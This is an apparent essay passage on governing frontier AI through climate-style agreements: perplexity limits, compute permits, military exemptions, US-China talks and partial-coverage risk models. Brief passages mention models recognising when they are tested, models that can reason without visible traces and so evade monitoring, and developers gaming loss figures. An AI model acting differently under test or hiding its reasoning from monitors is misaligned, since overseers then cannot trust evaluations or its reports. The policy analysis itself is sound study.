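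Pachocki had been a little more specific about where danger might begin, expecting further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 without knowing what they would be. OpenAI's best unreleased model had already reached 0.732 in November. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, OpenAI would take about two and a half months to get from 0.732 to 0.7.

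Perplexity is attractive for an agreement because it is one number, is available before the later stages of training, and reaches a ceiling more slowly than a test like MMLU. It also accounts for better algorithms, because it measures the result of training instead of the effort.

Developers do not yet measure perplexity in the same way. OpenAI measured it on a small, private sample of its own code. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) says in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so each token is easier to predict and its models look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared, secret text would solve much of this problem. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures are useful even before then, because they show how each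 developer's models change over time.

A deeper problem is that nobody knows in advance which capabilities a model will have at a given loss. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as observing that nobody had made such predictions. By contrast, climate scientists can estimate how much a tonne of methane will warm the planet before anyone emits it.

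### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The table gives some of Kaplan's figures, as 机器之心 reports them, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

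| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |

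GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3's capability score is 22 points higher. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The table also shows that losses are not currently comparable across companies. Astra's loss is more than three times Fable 5.2's, but their capability scores differ by only three points.

Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse than it is, for instance by changing how it finishes pretraining. This wouldn't harm the final product, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a model do badly on capability tests is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

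The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Kaplan's evidence comes from four recent Claude models. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the smallest model scored 3.19, the next two 3.10 and 2.79, and the largest 2.67. Kaplan rightly treats this as preliminary, since the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. On the other side, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

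The first objection is the strongest, because OpenAI's own figures support it. Perplexity can still be useful, since Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures. The two companies agree that several measures are needed, but nobody has a formula for combining them into one.

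### Permits for compute

Joel Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in 2026, would copy the carbon market more directly. He argues that compute is easier to regulate than capability because cloud companies already meter and bill it. His scheme has five steps:

1. A regulator defines which training runs are high-stakes, using compute and other signs of capability.
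2. It caps the total compute available for those runs over a given period.
3. Developers obtain permits, partly through auctions, and can trade them.
4. Independent evaluators set a risk multiplier for each developer, so that stronger safeguards reduce the number of permits it needs.
5. Random audits and rising penalties make compliance cheaper than evasion.

A developer planning a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need permits for 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP with a multiplier of 0.8, or 3 × 10²⁶ with a multiplier of 1.5. Better safeguards would lower the multiplier, so the developer could save money by improving them. Revenue from the permit auctions could pay for auditors and testing facilities in poorer countries.

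Christoph admits that "compute is not harm" and that permits could only be one layer of regulation. Regulators would have to decide which runs count as high-stakes, stop developers from splitting work to stay below the threshold, and keep monitoring from turning into government surveillance of private research. He notes that the EU's carbon market gave out too many permits at first and took years to work properly. Emissions under the scheme have since fallen by about 47%, although subsidies for renewable energy contributed to that.

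Christoph prefers compute because judging capabilities is subjective, but evaluators would have to make the same kind of judgement to set the risk multiplier, and developers would lobby hard over it. The cap would also need to shrink much faster than the EU's carbon cap, which currently falls by 4.3% of a fixed baseline each year. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a regulator must cut the cap by two thirds every year just to keep the permitted level of capability constant.

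### A total or a maximum

Even a perfect measure of capability would leave a larger problem, which is that AI risk does not add up across systems the way emissions do. Warming depends on total emissions, so ten power stations that emit a million tonnes each do the same damage as one that emits ten million.

AI risk may not add up the way CO2 emissions do. Ten training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP use the same total compute as one run of 10²⁶, but the large run could produce a dangerous ability that none of the smaller ones has. If a single system could cause a catastrophe, the harm depends more on the most dangerous system than on the total across all systems. This matters for Christoph's permits because trading lets one developer buy up compute from the others. The climate is unaffected by who ends up with carbon permits, but a trade in compute permits could enable the training run that everyone else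 most fears.

Some of AI's harms can be added up. One is data centres' electricity use, and a total makes sense for the permits that *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes to make AI more efficient and sustainable. Another is fraud, since each additional scam has its own victims.

Small, independent risks of catastrophe can also be added together, approximately. If ten developers each had a 1% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one of them did would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, close to the sum of 10%. Percentage points of risk could then serve as AI's equivalent of a tonne of CO2, but nobody can measure them, and the risks are not independent, since developers use similar methods and could all make the same mistake.

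### Comparing and adding up pledges

Under the Paris Agreement, some countries promise an absolute cut in emissions, while India promises to lower its emissions per unit of economic output. Analysts at the UN Environment Programme convert these pledges into tonnes, add them up and publish the gap between the total and what the temperature goals require. They can do this because they have models that link each kind of pledge to emissions, and emissions to warming.

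One state might pledge to limit AI training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP, another to require outside tests before any release, and a third to report serious incidents within three days. Each pledge is clear, and others could check whether the state keeps it. But there is no conversion factor for how many days of faster reporting are worth a tenfold cut in compute, so nobody could calculate whether the three pledges together are enough.

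States could still compare pledges of the same kind. The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models. Governments could also bargain as trade negotiators do, each deciding for itself whether another's offer is worth matching. But they could not publish an AI equivalent of the emissions gap, which review under the Paris Agreement relies on to show that current pledges fall short.

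Finding 6, that partial and voluntary commitments add up, requires contributions to be countable. They can be counted for AI harms that accumulate, such as electricity use, but not for a catastrophe that one system could cause. A unit of measurement cannot show whether partial restraint would make such a catastrophe less likely.

However, a limit on each system, unlike a limit on a total, does not require measurements that can be added together. An AI agreement could set a ceiling for every model using a capability score that only ranks them, as long as the ranking is reliable near the ceiling and someone outside the company can test the model before it is released. The second condition is harder to meet, because outsiders need the developer's permission, or a law, to test an unreleased model.

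## Whether civilian AI can be governed apart from military AI

Outside testing of an unreleased model is harder to arrange if the developer's government also wants the model for intelligence work or war. Governments rarely open military systems to inspectors, so the easiest course is to exclude military AI from civilian rules. This exclusion would be an ordinary use of what Keohane and Victor call flexibility, the other half of Finding 2, which lets different groups of states make different rules for different problems.

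Flexibility depends on being able to divide a problem into parts. Climate negotiators could treat refrigerants separately from forests because limiting one has little effect on the other. Civilian and military uses of AI may be harder to separate. In July 2025, for example, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which also sell models to the public.

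### Why inspections reveal too little or too much

Almost every technology has some military use, yet states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute much of the difference to two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Both use ships widely, while nuclear technology has a few important uses, mostly in isolated places.

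Each property creates its own problem for an agreement. If military and civilian versions look alike, states need a lot of information to catch cheating, which Vaynman and Volpe call the detection problem. If the technology is in wide use, an inspector checking one thing will also see others that the host wants to keep secret, which is the disclosure problem. The table gives one of their examples for each combination.

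| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow use | Best prospects (long-range missiles from 1970) | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) |
| Wide use | Agreement possible with few or no inspections (warships) | Worst prospects, or "dead zone" (satellites from 1970) |

Satellites moved from the best group for arms control to the worst. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell what Soviet satellites were for, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle. The Americans regarded it as civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan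 administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about other American systems.

### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. Military and civilian models are both files of numbers that developers train in much the same way on the same chips. Converting one to the other may take only some extra training or new instructions. AI is also spreading through both armies and economies.

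Suppose states agreed to use AI models only to defend computer networks, not to attack them. An inspector could count a data centre's chips and measure its electricity use to learn how much computing it did, but not what the computing was for. Examining the models and the records of their use might reveal the purpose, but the inspector could also learn how to copy the models, what their weaknesses were and what thousands of customers were doing with them.

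Researchers have proposed ways to limit what inspectors see. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips could save occasional snapshots of a model during training, so that an inspector could use digital fingerprints of the snapshots to check the developer's account of the run. This would help verify how much computation a model took, but would not reveal whether an army meant to use it.

The prediction that AI controls face "insurmountable challenges" is nevertheless stronger than the evidence for it. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies in 29 episodes, and only five fall in the dead zone. One is motor vehicles, for which they record neither an agreement nor an attempt at one, so the lack of agreement may have had nothing to do with verification. Another is biological weapons, which states did ban, although without any means of verification. AI is not among the cases. Their selection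 rules exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, as electricity does, and much military AI fits that description.

The theory also mainly concerns agreements that restrict military uses of a technology but permit civilian ones. A cap on all large training runs, like the one in the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted, would not require inspectors to know what a model was for. That would remove much of the detection problem, but states would have to give up civilian benefits as well as military ones and still let inspectors into sensitive sites.

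### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

An agreement that states can verify may still fail if one of them expects the other to gain more from it. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco put this concern about relative gains into a formula. If a state gains *a* from an agreement and its rival gains *b*, the agreement is worth

a − k(b − a)

to that state, where *k* measures how much it minds the gap. Say that states A and B could share methods for making AI models more reliable, and that A would gain 3 and B would gain 5. If A does not care about the gap (k = 0), sharing is worth 3 to it. At k = 1 the value falls to 1, and at k = 2 it is −1. Above k = 1.5, then, A turns down an agreement that would have made it better off.

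B could solve this by compensating A. If B gave A one unit, each would gain 4 and the value of *k* would no longer matter. But they would have to know roughly what each stood to gain, which is very hard to estimate while people are still discovering the technology's uses.

A state's sensitivity to a gap in gains, *k*, depends largely on what its rival could do with the extra gain. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that relative gains obstruct cooperation when states could use them against each other in war. Methods that make a diagnostic tool more reliable may also make a missile's guidance more reliable, so *k* is likely to be high between military rivals. A country that suffers fewer floods because of a climate agreement also becomes somewhat richer and could in principle spend the money on its army, but this military benefit is slow and indirect.

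The same is true of most trade. Governments have made an exception for goods with clear military value. During the Cold War, for example, the United States and its allies jointly restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc.

Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that relative gains matter less as more states take part, because a state that refuses to cooperate with one rival may fall behind all the others that do. Nearly every state belongs to the UN climate convention, and the WTO has 166 members, whereas two states lead the race to build the most capable AI.

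Even in climate politics, American senators objected to Kyoto partly because China would have no binding target, though they were mainly worried about jobs and industry. In AI, the concern is openly about security. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The restrictions also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

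Rivals can still share some things safely. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that the United States shared with the Soviet Union a technology for locking nuclear weapons against unauthorised use. Each side was safer if the other's weapons could not go off without orders. AI has fewer such measures than one might hope, because a method that makes a model follow its owner's instructions more faithfully also makes it a better weapon.

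### How climate and trade set security aside

Climate and trade negotiators mostly exempted military matters. When governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, they left out of national totals the emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter and from fuel sold for international shipping and aviation, which can include military fuel. The American military had pressed for such exclusions. The Paris Agreement does not repeat them, but in practice governments have much discretion in reporting military emissions, and many publish very little.

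In 2022 two research groups, Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, estimated that militaries produce about 5.5% of global emissions, with wide uncertainty. If every other source halved its emissions and militaries cut nothing, the total would fall by about 47% instead of 50%. That shortfall matters, but it would not defeat the purpose of a climate agreement.

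The trade exemption is potentially much larger. Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include trade in arms, trade in other goods to supply a military, and war or another "emergency in international relations". For decades governments seldom relied on the article in disputes, partly because each knew that others could use it too. No WTO panel ruled on it until 2019.

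In that first case, Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its goods from crossing Russian territory. The United States and Russia both argued that a member alone decides what its security requires. The panel disagreed and held that panels can check whether one of the listed circumstances exists, but that they then leave the member considerable room to judge what is necessary. Russia still won, because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine since 2014 amounted to an emergency.

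In 2020 a panel applied similar reasoning to Saudi Arabia's measures against Qatar, under the matching clause in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. It accepted the security defence for most of the measures, but not for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating Qatari sports channels. In December 2022 panels rejected the United States' security defence of its tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, finding that a worldwide glut of metal was not an emergency in international relations. The United States said that the WTO had no business reviewing its security decisions, and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members.

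The goods and measures in those cases often had only a weak link to security, but AI chips have a much stronger one. When China complained to the WTO about American chip controls that same month, the United States again replied that the organisation could not review a matter of national security. A panel might well accept a security defence for chips, since they supply military establishments directly. The trade regime can therefore do little about the part of the AI trade that governments disagree over most.

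### The military exclusions in AI rules

AI rules exempt military uses as well, although they draw the line in different places.

| Instrument | What it leaves out | What it still covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Systems that also have civilian uses, and general-purpose models on the EU market |
| Council of Europe convention | National defence; a party may also leave out activities that protect its national security | Other uses by public authorities, and private uses to an extent that each party decides |
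| UN scientific panel | The military domain | Scientific assessment of civilian AI |

The European Act's exclusion is the narrowest because of the word "exclusively". If a developer sells the same system to hospitals and to an army, the hospitals' use is still subject to the Act. The Council of Europe convention excludes national defence entirely. It makes the exclusion for national security activities optional and still requires states to respect international law, including their human rights obligations, in those activities. The UN panel may presumably study how well a commercial model can break into computer networks, but its mandate does not cover what armies do with that ability.

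An exemption does little harm if the activity it covers causes a small part of the damage and others cannot easily get their own activity to qualify. The climate regime's military exemption meets both conditions reasonably well, since an ordinary cement works cannot escape a carbon price by claiming to be a military site. GATT Article XXI, the security exception, was harmless as long as governments used it sparingly, but the steel case showed how much ordinary commerce a government can try to bring under it.

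The military exemption is also harmless for most AI rules. A law against biased hiring software protects job applicants just as well if the army can choose its own image-recognition tools.

Neither condition holds for the most capable models. The exempt system could be the most dangerous one. A developer could also exempt a training run by carrying it out under a defence contract. Under the European Act, a model built solely for a defence ministry would probably stay outside the rules until someone put it to civilian use. Dangers that arise in civilian work can also concern the military. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, found weaknesses in internet encryption while testing unreleased models.

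### The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

Military AI has its own forum in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties have discussed autonomous weapons since the mid-2010s. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes these as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The ICRC wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

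JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026, after a five-day conference, the parties agreed on a new mandate for their group of experts. The experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. A majority had wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol immediately, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported such a treaty or were open to one. But the 128 parties decide by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia contended that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

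Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the wording weakened during the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft still asked the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. Løvold regards the result as a non-committal process that lets either Russia or the United States veto binding rules later.

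The point about the veto seems right, but the parties did move a little. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the previous mandate, from 2023, which required the experts to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". They now have to produce the instrument itself by a set date. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", but that is generous because the text has no agreed legal force or required content.

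The talks partly support flexibility but also show its limits. A separate forum let states discuss weapons without holding up civilian rules, and the subject was narrow enough for many of them to agree on a draft. But the forum did not make the main military powers more willing to accept restrictions. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the reluctant states as those that have the technology. The other states could take the matter to a new forum, as campaigners did with landmines, but the resulting treaty would probably not bind the states whose weapons worry them most.

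The Geneva talks are also too narrow to cover everything that civilian rules leave out. A general-purpose model that plans a military campaign or breaks into an enemy's network does not necessarily select and attack a target, so it could fall outside both the talks and the UN panel's mandate. The American-led political declaration of 2023 on responsible military use of AI is broader, and more than fifty states have endorsed it, but it is not binding.

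### What the United States and China have put in writing

The two leading AI powers have also been talking to each other, and it helps to distinguish written commitments from what officials said about a meeting.

Both governments issued written statements on Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, which says that the two countries will hold an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It also says that their armed forces will separately conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. These are all commitments to talk, and none restricts what either country may build or use. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated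 Press report, describes the Chinese statement as light on details.

The stronger claim comes from Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he said no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne reports both versions. The first would cover a drone that picks its own target, but under the second a commander could order an attack and let machines choose every target.

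China's account of the meeting said AI should remain under human control, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement Bessent described. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The narrower version also fits better with American conduct in Geneva, where the United States was resisting an immediate move to binding rules that same week.

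A firmer precedent came in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. They could agree, even though neither could check that the other complied, because neither would gain an advantage by giving up human control.

### Lines that negotiators drew

People who doubt that civilian AI can be separated from military AI often contrast AI with nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use", since a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessing spent fuel into plutonium. AI has no such line, because the same model that helps chemists design drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

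Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disputes the nuclear half of this contrast in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on disagreement about where the line was. In her view, states set the thresholds through political, legal and technical negotiation, and adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

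The record supports Röhrlich. France reprocesses spent fuel for commercial reactors, so reprocessing has a peaceful use. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67%, well below the roughly 90% typical of weapons, but negotiators chose that limit, and centrifuges can enrich uranium beyond it. Vaynman and Volpe also class nuclear technology as having military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish, and quote a 1963 American intelligence estimate that the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

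A line between civilian and military uses can also appear because armed forces change how they use a technology. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos, space rockets had grown larger, and the United States no longer demanded on-site inspections to tell them apart. Armed forces might likewise come to run their own models on separate, secret computers. But this separation would be easier to cross than the one between missiles and space rockets, because anyone with access to a civilian model's files can copy them to a military computer in hours.

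So the lack of a natural line does not rule out an agreement on AI. But once nuclear negotiators had chosen their line, they had two advantages. Inspectors could measure enrichment and weigh material, and their visits revealed little else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only secrets about nuclear technology, and they also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. An inspection of a frontier AI developer, by contrast, could expose the technology behind a large part of a country's economy and armed forces.

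This is why Vaynman and Volpe, like Klyman and Piliero, suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea restricted dangerous manoeuvres but not the ships themselves. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. States can often observe behaviour without inspecting anyone's computers, but they usually learn of a violation only after the damage, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge. That delay may be acceptable for a stolen design or a reckless drone flight, but limits on behaviour offer much less protection against a system that could do irreversible harm the first time it fails.

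The flexibility to govern issues separately carries over to AI where rules concern a particular use. States can regulate medical tools, hiring software and autonomous weapons in different forums, at different speeds and with different members. This approach does not work for the most capable general-purpose models, because the same model is both the civilian product and the military asset. A civilian forum could regulate the version on sale but would have no authority over a defence ministry's copy, and a military forum would struggle to limit that copy without inspecting the company that made it.

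## Whether partial agreements reduce catastrophic risk when warnings are few

Any agreement on the most capable AI will probably leave some projects out, such as a military programme, a company in a country that refuses to join, or a group working with a copied model. Such gaps are tolerable in a climate agreement because every emissions cut helps (Finding 6), but they look much worse for AI if one developer could cause a catastrophe alone.

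An agreement that covers most AI developers can make a catastrophe less likely, even though it cannot rule one out. A developer outside the agreement might never cause a catastrophe, whereas a state that reflected sunlight on a large scale would almost certainly change the climate.

### Making eight developers out of ten safe

Suppose again that ten developers run independent risks of causing a catastrophe, each with a chance p over some period. The total risk is then

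1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If an agreement makes eight of them completely safe and leaves the other two as they were, the total risk becomes

1 − (1 − p)²

| Chance for each developer | Total risk with no agreement | Total risk with eight made safe | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 2.0% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 19% | 71% |
| 30% | 97% | 51% | 48% |

If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agreement that eliminates the risk from eight of them reduces the total risk by 79%, almost in proportion to its coverage, as with emissions. If each developer's chance is 30%, the same agreement still leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe.

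How much each new member reduces the total risk can also depend on how many developers have already joined. If each developer poses a 1% risk, making any one of them safe lowers the total by about one percentage point. At 30% each, making the first one safe only lowers the total from 97% to 96%, while making the last one safe lowers it from 30% to zero. So if AI is very dangerous, a small agreement achieves almost nothing, and most of the benefit comes from bringing in the last holdouts. This accounts for part of the dispute between people who would build up a regime complex gradually and people who want a strict treaty with near-universal reach, who may be making the same calculation with different values of p.

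If p is a yearly chance, the risk also accumulates. Two uncovered developers, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe per year, have an 18% chance of causing one within ten years, compared with 63% for all ten developers. A partial agreement of this kind mostly gives members more time, which is very valuable if they use it to bring in the holdouts or find better safety methods.

Two of the assumptions make the agreement look more effective than it would be. One is that all developers are equally risky, even though careful developers are more likely to join. Suppose eight careful developers each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and two careless ones each have a 5% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 13.3%, and making the eight careful developers perfectly safe would only lower it to 9.8%.

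The other assumption is that developers' risks are independent, which is false if they share a flaw. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that such a flaw exists, and any developer who has it will cause a catastrophe. The total risk is then 1% whether ten developers are exposed to the flaw or two, so an agreement that lowers the number exposed doesn't reduce the risk. Its members could still help if they found the flaw and published a remedy that outsiders had reason to adopt.

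### When activity moves to the developers left out

Climate economists call it leakage when emissions cuts inside an agreement cause emissions to rise outside it. Something similar could happen with AI if customers, investors and researchers left the eight covered developers for the other two.

Let q be the new, higher chance for each of the two. The agreement stops helping when the two together are as dangerous as all ten were before:

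(1 − q)² = (1 − p)¹⁰, so q = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

With p at 1%, this break-even point is 4.9%. If the risk at each outside developer rose to 3%, the total would be 5.9%, still well below the original 9.6%. If it rose to 6%, the total would be 11.6%, and the world would have been safer without the agreement. With p at 30%, the break-even point is 83%, so leakage is less likely to increase the total risk, mainly because the risk without the agreement was already so high.

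How much work moves to developers outside the agreement depends on what the agreement requires. A duty to test models before release would be a small burden on a developer, and few customers would leave over it. A halt to new training would give customers a strong reason to leave. If all the work of the eight developers that joined moved to the two that didn't, and risk rose in proportion to the work, each of the two would become about five times as risky and the total risk would not change. The total could even rise, because the work would be concentrated in two very large projects and the developers who refuse to join may be the least careful.

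Leakage has limits, though. Followers learn from leaders by reading their research and training on their models' outputs, so when leaders slow down, followers do too, at least until they catch up. Members can also reduce the benefits of staying out by denying outsiders advanced chips or access to their markets. The Montreal Protocol banned trade with non-members for the same reason.

### Experiments with a dangerous threshold

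The calculations above take membership as given and don't address whether players who fear a common disaster will do enough to prevent it. Economists have studied that question in laboratory experiments. The players' contributions are added together, so they resemble emissions cuts more than restraint by a single developer, but the experiments show what happens when nobody knows where the danger begins.

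Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the best-known early version in 2008, with 30 groups of six students. Each student started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the treatment, that everyone lost what they had left. Five of the ten groups reached the target when the chance of loss was 90%, one of ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%.

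A player who paid a fair share of the target spent €20 and had €20 left. If nobody paid, a player would keep an average of €36 at the 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. Refusing to pay was sensible at the 10% risk but a mistake at 90%, where half the groups still failed. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told IPS that the groups that failed could learn and do better if they played again. An irreversible catastrophe would not allow another attempt.

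Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players, unlike Milinski's students, do not know the target. They put 400 students into groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four treatments. Each student could spend €11 on up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1, and had another €20 that could not be spent. Each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost a further sum, called the "impact". Before buying, players announced a target and a personal pledge, neither of them binding.

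| Treatment | Chips needed | Impact | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything certain | 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Uncertain impact | 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Uncertain threshold | 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both uncertain | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the threshold for disaster was ruinous, even though the players who faced it had announced higher targets than the others. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did no harm.

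The reason is that uncertainty about the threshold lowers the value of one more chip to the person who buys it. Suppose the threshold is 150 and everyone else has bought 15 chips. A player who leaves out the last expensive chip saves €1 but gives up €0.05 and brings on a sure loss of €15, so it pays to buy the chip. In earlier theoretical work, Barrett had written that in this favourable case, with a known threshold, "nature herself enforces an agreement". Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, each extra chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, the chip brings its buyer €0.20 and the whole group €2, but it costs the buyer €1. Uncertainty has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if everyone bought more, but nobody gains by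 doing it alone.

The same reasoning gives the amount of uncertainty that cooperation can survive. An expensive chip is worth buying only if €15 divided by the width of the range, plus €0.05, comes to at least €1, which means a range no wider than 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested that prediction with five treatments of ten groups each:

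| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The break comes where the theory puts it, between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. (The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they are probably the same groups, so this is less of an independent replication than it looks.)

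For AI, the threshold would be the level of capability at which a system could cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows it to within 10%. However, the limit of 15.8 chips depends on the size of the loss. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the limit would be 158 chips, and cooperation could be stable even with the widest range. Governments and companies might therefore hold back despite great uncertainty if they agreed that an AI catastrophe would destroy them and each believed that its own restraint changed the odds.

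In the certain treatment, two of the 100 players bought far fewer chips than they had pledged, and each caused a group of ten to fail. When success leaves no margin, defection by 2% of players is enough to make a fifth of the agreements fail.

### Whether a late warning helps

Uncertainty about a threshold may shrink as it comes closer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, simulated this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute over ten rounds, and a group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of those groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

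On average, groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% for groups that knew only the original range. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 did not raise the chance (38%). One that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance to 61%, but with only ten groups per treatment, the increase was not statistically significant. Even with this narrower range, most groups aimed for the middle, although another $2 from each player would have guaranteed that they avoided the loss.

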